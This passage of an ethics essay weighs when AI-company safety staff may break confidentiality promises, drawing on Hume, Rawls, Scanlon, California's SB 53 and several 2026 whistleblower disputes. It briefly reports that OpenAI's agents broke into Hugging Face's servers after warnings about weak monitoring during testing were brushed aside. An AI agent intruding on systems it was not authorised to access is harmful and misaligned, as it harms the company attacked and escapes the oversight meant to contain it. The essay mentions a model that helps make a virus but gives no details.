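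A dispute at OpenAI that autumn showed how much depends on who receives the information. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If that is true, they did not break a promise of secrecy.

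*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. Bullock added that this did not make the firings right.

### Changing the rule and breaking it

Hume, Rawls and Scanlon never discussed confidentiality clauses like those at AI companies, so any verdict on these clauses is an inference from their accounts of promising. Rawls's account is the easiest to apply because it suits legal rules best.

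California's legislators could properly weigh the value of secrecy against the danger of hidden risks because they were deciding what every large AI developer may ask of its safety staff. The law is public, so a company that hires the tester knows that she may go to the attorney general, and it can still count on her not to send its designs to a competitor. Because the exception is now part of the rule, as the dropped third strike is part of baseball, she does not set her promise aside by using it.

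Suppose she sends her results to a reporter instead, because she estimates that publicity will do more good than harm. She may be right, but the rule remains the same for everybody else, and her employer could not have known that her silence depended on her estimates. If she wants to argue for changing the rule, she has to defend one that lets all employees publish secrets whenever they think it best. Companies would know about that rule and would probably show worrying test results to fewer people. Safety staff might lose access to the evidence they need, and so might the outside evaluators whom companies have only recently begun to let in, as Nolan notes.

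SB 53 forbids companies to enforce the banned clauses as well as to write them, so unlike a new rule in baseball, it also affects promises that employees made before it took effect. A company might complain that it is getting less secrecy than it bargained for, but legislators can reply that employment contracts have always been subject to changes in the law, and that no company was entitled to assume it could hide a danger to large numbers of people from the attorney general forever.

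Google has been slower to change old promises. Staff at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, have petitioned against a clause that forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not updated existing ones. The company says it does not plan to enforce the clause against former employees.

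Google's assurance does not quite release former employees from their promise, just as a lender who says he won't sue has not forgiven the debt. If Google no longer wants them to keep silent, it could tell them so, as OpenAI did. Otherwise the clause will mainly restrain people who take their promises seriously or don't trust Google's assurance.

On Rawls's account, the tester can also plead that silence would have had extremely severe consequences, a defence that does not depend on any statute. She would have to show that people were likely to die and that nobody she had told was going to prevent it.

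### Promises made under pressure

An ordinary confidentiality agreement resembles a wounded man's bargain with his surgeon, which Hume thought binding. The company pays the employee a salary and shares its secrets, and she agrees not to pass them on. Needing the job badly does not by itself cancel her promise, just as the wounded man's need does not cancel his.

Signing OpenAI's exit papers looks more like making a promise to Hume's robber, which created no duty. If the equity already belonged to the departing employee, the company was threatening to take his property unless he promised to keep quiet. The company might have replied that its contracts had always given it power over the equity, which would make its offer a hard bargain rather than a threat. Hume would probably have decided by asking which rule is better for society. If people had to honour such promises, employers would have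 a reason to hold back earned pay until staff agreed to keep quiet.

Scanlon's later wording excludes promises made under objectionable constraint or without an adequate understanding of the situation. His argument also assumes that people can easily decline to make a promise, but Kokotajlo could decline only by risking nearly $2 million. The ban on mentioning the agreement made it harder for prospective OpenAI employees to learn what they might have to sign when they left.

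Neither point helps the tester much, because she joined freely and knew that she was promising secrecy. She did not know what she would discover, but that is true of anyone who agrees to keep future secrets. If the company had known about the danger when it hired her and assured her that there was none, Sidgwick's exception for promises that depend on a false statement might apply.

### Secrets that endanger other people

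In Scanlon's Guilty Secret, the acquaintance's silence about Harold's embarrassing story harms nobody. If the story were that Harold was about to poison a reservoir, hardly anyone would think her promise required her to keep it from the police.

Scanlon's test can explain the difference. The people who drink the water could reasonably reject a principle that required her to stay silent, since they would bear a terrible risk they had never agreed to. Similarly, the people the virus could kill have a much stronger objection to the tester's silence than her employer has to her speaking. The tester may therefore tell somebody, whether we say that her promise never covered this information or that she has a special justification for revealing it.

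But she may not be free to tell everybody. If her results explain how the model helps people make a virus, publishing them could endanger the people she wants to protect. Those people could reasonably reject a permission to publish the details, while insisting that someone with the power to stop the release see them. California's legislators exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law out of a similar worry that the contents might threaten public safety.

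The objection also becomes weaker as the danger becomes less specific. A general belief that advanced AI may cause human extinction would be an excuse for publishing anything. The words "specific and substantial" in SB 53 exclude that belief, and Hume's view that an exception should have "the qualities of a general rule" probably would too. The tester's evidence, however, concerns one model and one capability, and another expert can repeat her test.

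When the tester made her promise, she could have added "unless I find that a release could kill many people and you go ahead anyway". A responsible company would have lost very little by accepting that condition, but it would have had good reason not to hire her if she had added "unless I think the public would benefit from knowing".

### When the law comes late

A defender of leaking will point out that the tester would have had none of SB 53's protections in 2024. California's governor signed the act 16 months after OpenAI's exit terms became public, and the federal bill has been in committee for more than 18 months. A company can train and release a dangerous model in less time than that.

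Official channels can also fail. Constantin describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress, who wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Some months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An attorney general's office might do no better if nobody there can judge a technical warning before the release date.

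The defender can add that some protections exist because people broke their word. OpenAI dropped its terms only after Vox described an agreement that signers were forbidden to mention, and whoever showed it to the reporter may have been bound by it. But the evidence is mixed, since Kokotajlo was free to speak because he had refused to sign.

Sofia Liguori is a clearer example. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, publicly criticised Google's military contracts despite the lifetime ban. Within weeks, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. Her colleagues' petition may have mattered as much as her criticism.

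An act consequentialist can count these results in favour of the people who spoke. Rawls would need another kind of reason. In *A Theory of Justice*, he defended some civil disobedience, which he defined as openly breaking a law, for reasons of conscience, to change laws or policies. He was writing about laws, not promises, but Liguori's conduct has some of the same features. She used her own name, accepted the risk that Google would sue her, and argued publicly about its conduct, so Google could answer her and everyone could judge the dispute. An anonymous leaker avoids the penalty, and may have good reason to, but nobody can question her about her motives or about what else she might disclose.

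People can often warn the public without revealing secrets. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. A general warning like his would not help the tester much, because her company could deny that its model was dangerous, and her proof is confidential.

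Her case for going to a newspaper is strongest if she has already shown the evidence to her managers and the attorney general, neither has acted, and the company will release the model tomorrow. California's SB 53 would not protect her for telling a reporter, and she might lose her job. But she could defend her decision with a rule that every company could know in advance: an employee may go public when the danger is specific and close and the authorities have failed to act. The EU's directive has a similar rule for breaches of the law. She should still leave out the details that would help someone make the virus.
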